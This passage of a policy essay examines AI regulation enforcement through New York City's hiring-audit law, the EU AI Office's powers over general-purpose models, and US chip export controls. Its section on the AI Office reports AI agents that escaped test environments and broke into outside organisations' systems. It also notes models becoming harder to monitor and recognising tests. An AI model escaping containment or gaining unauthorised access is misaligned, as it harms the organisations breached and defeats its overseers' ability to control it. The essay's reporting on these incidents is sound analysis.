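The city's approach changed in 2026. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became head of DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, along with pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, which covers a council hearing in October, reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees.

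More staff would address the department's complaint about resources. They would not by themselves change who decides whether an employer falls under the law.

### Compliance that never formed

There is little sign that compliance was once higher and then eroded. A month after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues found audits from 14 employers. Their larger search that autumn found 18, and the city later reviewed 32 companies that researchers and civil liberties campaigners had identified. The three counts used different methods, so they do not show a trend, but none suggests that most employers complied at first and then stopped. Compliance probably never spread beyond a small group. Repeating the 2023 search would show whether that group has since grown or shrunk.

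Much of this happens because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. If two companies use identical software but only one gives the score more weight than any other factor, only that company needs an audit. An outsider who wanted to challenge either company would have to know how its managers make decisions. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not the kind the law covers. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. This would remove most of the ambiguity, but it would also require audits from employers that barely look at the scores.

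That freedom also undermines the belief that others are doing their share, which is central to Levi's account of compliance. An employer that finds no audit on a rival's website cannot tell whether the rival is exempt or breaking the law.

Because DCWP depends on complaints, it is unlikely to detect violations even by employers the law clearly covers. Its *Worker Protection Metrics* list 734 complaints in 2025 under the laws that protect delivery workers and 829 from freelancers, but have no separate entry for Local Law 144. Settlements and orders that year under the worker protection laws included in those figures provided for $44 million in restitution. The department can enforce laws when workers know that something has gone wrong, as when a courier sees that his pay is short, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored her.

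Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have searched for violations itself. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's office concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The department could at least read what employers had published, as it did for 32 of them.

The low fines are less of a problem than the low chance of having to pay them. A fine of $1,500 a day is small for a bank, but it adds up to more than half a million dollars over a year. In the compliance calculation used earlier, a 1% chance of detection would reduce the expected penalty to about $5,500 a year. Raising that chance to 20% would increase the expected penalty to about $110,000 without changing the fine.

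An employer that honestly publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination suit, and no federal rule protects it from liability for disclosing the figure. Wright and colleagues argue that lawyers may therefore advise clients to risk the city's fine, since a suit could cost much more. Their example gives this argument little support, because iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants, which is less than the maximum annual fine under Local Law 144. But the city hardly ever imposes the fine, so a lawsuit can still be the bigger worry.

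The federal risk may have changed since then. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, withdrew its guidance on AI in 2025, although the law still applies to automated decisions. If fear of the agency had been the main obstacle, more employers should have published audits afterwards, but nobody seems to have checked whether they did.

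Employers have a reason not to publish their audits, because the results could be used against them in a lawsuit. They also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so they can stay silent safely. Higher fines would do little about either problem. Protecting employers that publish honestly would make disclosure less risky, but it could also deprive applicants of evidence they need in court.

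### The case for a flawed first law

Wright and colleagues still defend Local Law 144 as a start. It created work for auditors and made some employers measure what their software did, discuss it and consider whether they needed the software. The state audit supports this defence in one respect. Its 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled from published audits. Without the published audits, the Comptroller's office would have had much less to test the city's work against.

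Practitioners have also learned from the law. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe how their firm, Eticas, collected published audits and built software to help employers comply. They offer lessons for other cities and states on the data an audit needs, the groups it should include and the measures it should use. Eticas has a commercial interest in more such laws, but a legislature could hardly have identified the problems it encountered before anybody had carried out the audits.

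There is not yet a settled method for these audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different results for the same tool, and an employer could hire the auditor whose approach suited it better.

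Later laws differ from New York's. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), an Illinois law in force since January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI in employment decisions with a discriminatory effect or without notifying employees. An employer in Illinois therefore cannot meet its duties just by publishing an unfavorable audit result. New York's auditors and methods could still be useful there, since an employer accused of discriminatory effects will need some way to measure them.

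## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act also covers hiring software, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed those rules until December 2027. Six days after the postponement took effect, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on *general-purpose* models. These models can be used for many tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

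Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Office has been able to enforce those duties for only four months. That is enough time to see whether companies answer its letters, but not whether the Office will fine anyone or whether the courts would uphold a fine.

### Authority over a market

The Office's mandate is much firmer than that of the High Representative in Bosnia, whose strongest powers are not in the peace agreement he enforces. The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments passed the AI Act in 2024, and the Act lists each of the Commission's powers over developers.

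The Act's duties fall on developers that place general-purpose models on the European market, as the news site EUbusiness explains, so a company in California must obey the Act if it places a model there. American developers had no vote on the law, but they can avoid it by not selling in Europe, which few of them want to do. Their wish to sell there gives the Office more leverage than the data regulators had over Clearview, which had no European sales to lose. The Office has less leverage over a developer that gives its model away, since an order to withdraw the model would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

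A developer also cannot switch to another regulator the way OpenAI did during the Italian case. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so opening a subsidiary in Dublin would not transfer the case.

### From a letter to a withdrawal

The Act gives the European Commission a series of increasingly severe powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the procedure for evaluations and fines.

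| Step | What the Commission can do | What protects the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | Demand documents and other evidence of compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Model evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The developer can object that an expert is not independent |
| Corrective measures | Require the developer to reduce a risk | The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
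| Market restriction | Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The developer can go to the EU's Court of Justice |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply |

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if it finds signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

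The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3% equals €15 million. A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Even a 5% chance of paying that fine has an expected cost of €30 million, far more than any penalty New York can threaten under its hiring law.

For an evaluation, the Commission can ask for any access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, and can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that cannot see the test will find it harder to prepare its next model for it. This addresses part of the problem that Gasser and colleagues describe, although a model may still recognise that it is being tested.

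In April 2026 the technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) asked for stronger rights of defence and better protection of models during evaluations. The final procedure lets a developer's outside lawyers and experts read nearly the whole file without redactions, but limits the developer's reply to 50 pages. The Commission must also look at an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous year, which is a useful precaution against capture.

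### A year of duties without penalties

From August 2025, every developer of a general-purpose model had to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used for training. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", also had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. Nobody could fine developers for breaking these rules until August 2026.

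A voluntary code of practice lets companies show that they meet these duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed nothing. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law and prove its compliance in some other way. On Beetham's account, the Commission can still hold companies to what they signed.

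During that first year the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues," in which its staff talk with developers about their practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks the Commission's first tool of choice and says they will continue now that it has stronger ones.

The talks had mixed results. In March 2026, an official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* likewise reports that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had published detailed summaries, but the leading commercial developers had described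 their data only in broad terms.

Yet OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about serious security incidents in July 2026 before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The most likely reason for the difference is that a private warning about an incident the company will soon announce anyway does it little harm, while a detailed summary of training data gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit, much as a published bias audit helps a rejected job applicant in New York. The companies did cooperate, but that is weak evidence that they would accept a demand that could do them serious harm.

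### The Omnibus and the habit of waiting

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus postponed the rules for *high-risk* systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

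The case for the delay is that the EU was not ready for its own rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the original proposal tied the new date to the readiness of technical standards and ways to check that products meet them. A company that wants to obey but has no standard to follow may spend money on the wrong measures and still be fined. An authority that admits it is not ready and changes the date gives companies reason to believe it keeps its side of the bargain, which Levi considers essential to voluntary compliance.

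The new bans support this defence. The Commission had opened an investigation of X in January 2026, under a different law, after its chatbot Grok produced manipulated sexual images. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* mentions the investigation alongside the bans. The legislature relaxed the timetable where preparations were late and tightened the law where people were already being harmed, which looks like judgement rather than simply giving in to lobbying.

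But the delay mainly addressed the concerns of the companies that must comply. Job applicants and borrowers have to wait sixteen months longer for protection. The legislature also settled the matter very late. Negotiators had expected a deal by the end of April, according to Mondaq, but they disagreed about which product laws to include. Companies therefore spent the spring preparing for a deadline they expected to be postponed, and those that had prepared early benefited least from their work.

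Whether this teaches companies to wait depends on how likely they think another postponement is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm selling hiring software puts off its preparations for 2027. If the date moves again, the firm saves €200,000. If the date holds, last-minute work and lost customers cost it an extra €500,000. With q for the chance of another postponement, s for the saving and r for the cost of rushing, waiting pays when

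q × s > (1 − q) × r.

In this example, a firm gains by waiting only if the chance of another delay is above 71%. At 50% it would still prepare, because waiting would bring an expected gain of €100,000 and an expected loss of €250,000. At 80% it would wait. A second postponement can therefore do lasting damage even if the first was harmless, because it would give firms good reason to expect a third. Firms' preparations in 2027 will show how the first postponement changed their expectations.

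Repeated postponement explains little of the AI Office's strength or weakness so far. The Act has had one major postponement, which did not affect the rules on general-purpose models, and the law included the year without penalties from the beginning. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* notes that the Omnibus even expanded the Office's enforcement powers. The Office now also supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and those built into very large platforms and search engines. An elected parliament voted for this expansion, whereas the High Representative in Bosnia expanded his powers through his own practice.

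### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within about three weeks of gaining them, though accounts disagree about the day it sent its first requests for information. A legal guide on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* rules out the later date, because it reported on 26 August that the first requests had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

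The requests were binding, despite their title, "Simple request for information". The title probably causes confusion because, for some AI systems, the Act uses "simple" for requests that a company may decline to answer. These letters concerned general-purpose models, whose developers have a legal duty to reply. Euractiv explains that if a company did not reply, the Commission would first send another request, and could fine the company only if it ignored that one too.

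The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after its release. It separately sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about it.

Virkkunen said that some developers did not get the safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Developers could thus avoid a formal letter by cooperating, which gives them a reason to take the informal talks seriously as long as they believe a letter can lead to harsher measures.

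ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies replied to the safety questions. By then the Commission wanted to know about something more specific.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. More than 700 *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, took part. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that by September a Commission spokesman was saying it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control.

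On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and which models were involved. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Office asked what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. An overseer that relies on self-reporting cannot learn from even an honest company about problems the company has missed.

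KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. An Italian report in October that the Commission had already opened an investigation was therefore premature.

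Formal proceedings would raise a legal problem. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market but not those under test, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during a test but does once a model escapes and affects the European market. That reading is strained, because breaking into someone else's server does not place a model on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a better argument, that the developers failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. The Commission's position would be stronger still if a company was already selling the same model in Europe when it escaped, because the duty to assess that model's risks would already have applied.

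The Commission has moved more slowly than the Garante did against ChatGPT, but a court ruling that rejected its reading of the Act would damage its authority more than a few months' delay.

### Staff and Washington

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A Commission official gave Soares slightly different figures: 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in the compliance team and 145 in the whole Office. Together, the two teams have about two people for each of the 30-odd companies that received the copyright questions. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

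The staff shortage did not stop the Office from sending its first requests quickly, because writing to a company takes little work. Checking the answers takes far more, and the Commission was still building its own secure test environments in September. Staffing is therefore a plausible reason why the Office has asked many questions but has announced no evaluation of a model. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, called for the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, such as how much computing power they used, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. More staff would help with that, but they could not reveal an incident that the developer never noticed.

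American political pressure has had less visible effect. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission still sent its AI Act requests the next month. By September, according to etailment, Google had changed how it displays search results, so American companies do sometimes give way to the EU despite their president's objections.

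The AI Office has not yet imposed a heavy burden on an American developer, though, and a large fine would test its political backing more severely than a questionnaire. Trump's position also weakened in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Bloomberg reported the planned proceedings a month later. The Commission may have waited for the election, but the timing fits ordinary procedure equally well. Bloomberg also says that the Commission first approached the two companies in October, and it could hardly have decided on proceedings before their replies arrived in late November.

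Campaigners who support the Office seem to worry more about whether it will act than about whether companies will comply. Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission's leaders to use the new powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By that estimate, the Commission has until early February to go beyond asking questions.

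### Experts, interest groups and complaints

Three arrangements involve people from outside the Commission in some of the Office's work. The Brussels Times reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office's enforcement, and that the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, which could reduce the capacity gap faster than recruiting officials would. Punto Informatico reports that the Office followed the panel's advice when it sent its questions about the incidents. This expertise can address doubts about the Office's competence, but not about its right to supervise American models.

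The advisory forum includes companies and civil society. At its second meeting, on 16 November, its members elected two chairs for two-year terms, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company, and discussed whether to work on AI companions or agents. The forum only advises, and the Commission chooses its members, so Cohen and Suzor's warning about consultation run by the powerful applies to it. It is also too new for anyone to point to a decision it has changed.

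The complaint channels give outsiders more independence, because outsiders can use them to raise subjects the Commission did not choose. The Office has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and *downstream providers*, the businesses that build products on somebody else's model. Downstream providers have a legal right to complain about the model's developer. If their complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must let them comment before it closes the case.

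The people who can use these channels are more likely than New York's job applicants to know that something has gone wrong. An employee can see what a developer does internally, and a downstream provider knows when it has not received the documents it needs. But both have reasons to stay quiet. The employee may risk her career, and the downstream provider would be accusing the supplier its product depends on.

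The Commission has told the public little. It has not named the companies that received its first requests, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats them alike. This secrecy falls short of the openness that Buchanan and Keohane require. It is easier to defend while officials are still reading the replies than it will be once they decide which companies to pursue.

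## American export controls on AI chips

The United States limits what its own companies may sell abroad, unlike the EU's AI Office, which polices what developers sell in Europe. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China and would refuse applications by default.

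The controls have lasted four years and two months, long enough to compare officials' original reasons with their current ones and to see what sellers and buyers do when a restriction persists. It is too early to tell whether Chinese chipmakers will catch up, since China's target date for leading the industry is 2030.

### Where the line runs

The Bureau measures a chip by its *total processing performance*, which is the trillions of operations it can do in a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, rates its A100 chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the chip's total processing performance is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but the rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, which is the A100's rate.

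The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia responded by slowing the connection between chips to 400 gigabytes a second and selling the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

In October 2023 the Bureau replaced connection speed with *performance density*, which is total performance divided by the chip's area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The new measure covers small, powerful chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total performance score of about 2,370 is just under the 2,400 at which the new rule would have covered it. Nvidia gave it very fast memory, which often matters more than processing speed for running a finished model.

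Nvidia thus obeyed each rule while reducing its effect, much like the New York employers who use hiring software in ways that fall outside the city's definition. When a threshold is published, a designer can always work out how much to cut from a chip to stay below it.

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, so a law that covered only shipments from the United States would miss many of them. The *foreign direct product rule* treats a chip made abroad as subject to American law if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau applied this rule in 2020 to chips for the Chinese company Huawei, in 2022 to advanced chips more generally, and in 2024 to more of the machines that make them. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, and a factory that ignored the rule could lose access to both. The United States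 can therefore put pressure on a factory in Taiwan without sending anyone there, but this is still territorial control because it works through orders and penalties against companies that need American suppliers.

### Reasons that kept changing

The Bureau of Industry and Security said it aimed its 2022 and 2023 rules at chips "critical for military advantage". By December 2024 the goal had widened to delaying China's advanced AI and impairing China's chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The table lists the main changes and the reasons officials gave for them.

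| Date | Change | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and for equipment to make them | Limit China's military modernisation |
| October 2023 | Density test, and licences for more countries | Close loopholes |
| December 2024 | Limits on fast memory and more chipmaking tools | Delay China's AI and its chip industry |
| January 2025 | "Diffusion rule" on chip exports worldwide | Stop China getting computing power through third countries |
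| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | It might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | It would burden American firms and offend friendly countries |
| August 2025 | H20 sales approved, with 15% of proceeds for the government | Keep Chinese developers using American technology |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the stronger H200 | Strengthen the "American technology ecosystem" |
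| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies | Stop them getting round the controls remotely |

The diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these controls. It exempted eighteen close partners from licensing, capped the computing power that most other countries could buy, and kept the presumption that license applications for China and Russia would be refused. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. The Trump administration announced two days before that deadline that it would not enforce the rule.

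The H20's return did more damage to the controls' justification. Nvidia had taken a $5.5 billion charge when the government stopped the sales in April, and by August it could sell the same chip if it gave up 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a statute bars the Bureau from charging for licences. Even if the payment was lawful, it did not make a dangerous chip any safer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "4th best" chip, but if officials thought it had never been very dangerous, it is hard to see why they stopped its sale in April.

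In July 2025 the Bureau also lifted its licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. Once officials trade a security rule for a concession, foreign governments have reason to treat every other rule as negotiable.

The H200 followed in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms. A chip qualifies if its total performance is below 21,000 and its memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's figures are about 15,800 and 4,800. The seller may ship to China no more than half of what it ships to American customers, and may not delay any American order. An American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone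 who uses the chips remotely. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

Several of these conditions protect American customers' supply of chips, which was not part of the original military argument. The comparison with Bosnia led to the prediction that open-ended powers grow unless someone else limits them. The controls fit that prediction only partly, because the Bureau sometimes allowed more exports. Its discretion over who could sell what, and on which terms, still grew steadily.

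The rule of November 2026 extends that discretion to computing power rented remotely. It requires a licence to supply any data centre, in whatever country, that rents Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total performance, or about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies. The November document also formally ended the diffusion rule, although that rule would have let companies export more than twice as much computing power without a licence, according to a calculation in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

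WilmerHale also doubts that the Bureau has legal authority for every part of the new rule. The Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. It had also supported a bill that would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. The Italian data regulator's fine against OpenAI was overturned because of a similar weakness.

Congress may soon act itself. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence act. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation above the H200, from China for at least 18 months. None of the bills was law yet, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

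### Allies, chip companies and Beijing

The controls depend on allied governments because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips and Japan has important toolmakers. Both countries negotiated with Washington over matching restrictions. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes a December 2024 bargain in which the United States exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its new rules on chipmaking tools and expected them to announce their own. Their agreement is weak evidence that they thought the policy was right, because the American rules would probably have applied to them if they had refused.

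Other allies had less to bargain with. The diffusion rule put Poland, a NATO member, in the tier with capped purchases. In September 2025 the Bureau withdrew the standing permission that let South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix send controlled equipment to their Chinese factories. The European Commission has sought its own power to control such exports, but CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* predicts slow progress because all 27 member states would have to agree.

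Another bill before Congress, the Match Act, would have American officials negotiate with allies for a set period and then impose the controls on foreign toolmakers even if the allies had not agreed. ASML, one of these toolmakers, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Lawmakers have softened the bill slightly, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so. Governments that negotiate under such a deadline may comply for years without being persuaded that the controls are justified.

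*American chip companies* have lost sales and fought to get them back. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the Chinese market could reach about $50 billion. He argues that keeping American firms out of China only helps their Chinese rivals. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but American officials came to a similar view. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they hoped controlled H200 sales would slow China's drive for independence.

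On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason, but politics is a likely one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Huang had resigned five days earlier after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, though Beijing denies having tried to spy on him. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump lobbied it. Trump's role in choosing the head of a company his administration regulates invites suspicion of regulatory capture, and Democrats have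 promised to investigate.

Nvidia could also afford to stop. Its revenue grew 73% in a quarter when it recorded no H200 sales to China, and it has a backlog of orders for newer chips. In the compliance calculation used earlier, obeying costs a firm little if it can use the same factory capacity to supply other customers. If demand elsewhere weakened, complying with the same rules would cost Nvidia far more, whatever it thought of them.

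The United States imposed the controls without asking for China's consent, but they give Washington leverage only as long as Chinese customers want American chips. Beijing has tried to reduce that demand. After the United States approved the H20 in 2025, Chinese authorities urged firms to avoid it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for them. By January 2026, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

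Chinese companies were keener on American chips than their government was. Several large internet firms each obtained about 10,000 H200s in 2026, and regulators considered letting firms import American chips only if they also bought Chinese ones. In the earlier switching calculation, customers decide for themselves, but here the state pushed companies towards substitutes that many of them did not yet prefer. The prediction that technical control drives people to look for substitutes therefore holds more clearly for the Chinese government than for the companies.

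### Why a chokepoint wears out

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain this pattern in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks, such as those for payments or internet traffic, tend to concentrate on a few hubs that almost everyone uses because sharing them is efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

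Once a state uses a chokepoint, countries that could previously treat their dependence as a harmless way to save money have to plan for the next cut-off, and an expensive domestic substitute starts to look like insurance. Each successful substitute leaves the controller with less to withhold. Rivals also look for chokepoints of their own. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, and the 2025 deal over chip design software showed that such restrictions can win concessions.

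The theory doesn't explain all of China's effort, because Beijing adopted its plan for an independent chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls. Nobody can directly measure how much the controls sped up that effort, because nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without them, but it is possible to estimate how far China has replaced foreign chips with its own.

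China's own output of AI chips is still small. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. American rules have restricted it since December 2024. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030. The figures for 2030 are much less certain than those for 2026, because they depend on how quickly Chinese memory makers expand, while the 2026 figures are based on what is known about factories and memory stocks.

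Estimates of China's total computing power are rougher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggled chips and rented Western capacity, and got a total equivalent to about 2.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. A separate ChinaTalk estimate worked backwards from how much computing Chinese AI services need and reached 2.8 million, but its author admits to a good deal of guesswork and warns that both figures may be wrong and agree only by coincidence. The H100 equivalent is also a crude unit because it compares chips by peak speed, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100 even though its memory is faster.

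A large part of that total arrived in breach of the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were diverted through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's computing power. Known cases account for nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median is an estimate of what investigators missed. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that diverted chips supplied 10% of China's new computing power for training models, with a range of 1% to 40%.

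Despite the diversion, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The estimate leaves out some chips, but a moderate undercount would not close a gap that large. The controls don't fully explain China's low share. American companies' enormous spending on data centres would have shrunk it anyway, and Beijing itself turned chips away.

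Chinese models lag much less than Chinese chips do. On an index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks, they trailed the best American models by four to fourteen months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and by about seven months on average. Benchmarks measure what a developer's best model can do, but not how many customers the developer can serve or how many experiments it can run, where a shortage of chips may hurt more. The controls have failed so far if they were meant to keep Chinese developers years behind, but they have probably helped if the aim was to keep those developers short of computing power.

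### Is delay worth having?

Defenders of the controls can accept that a chokepoint weakens over time and still want to use it. McGuire (2025), who worked on export policy at the White House and the State Department, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking tools were among the most powerful instruments the United States has in its competition with China. CSIS thinks the Dutch ban on exporting ASML's best machines should keep China from making the most advanced chips. A lead of a few years could be valuable if AI changes most during those years, whatever happens later.

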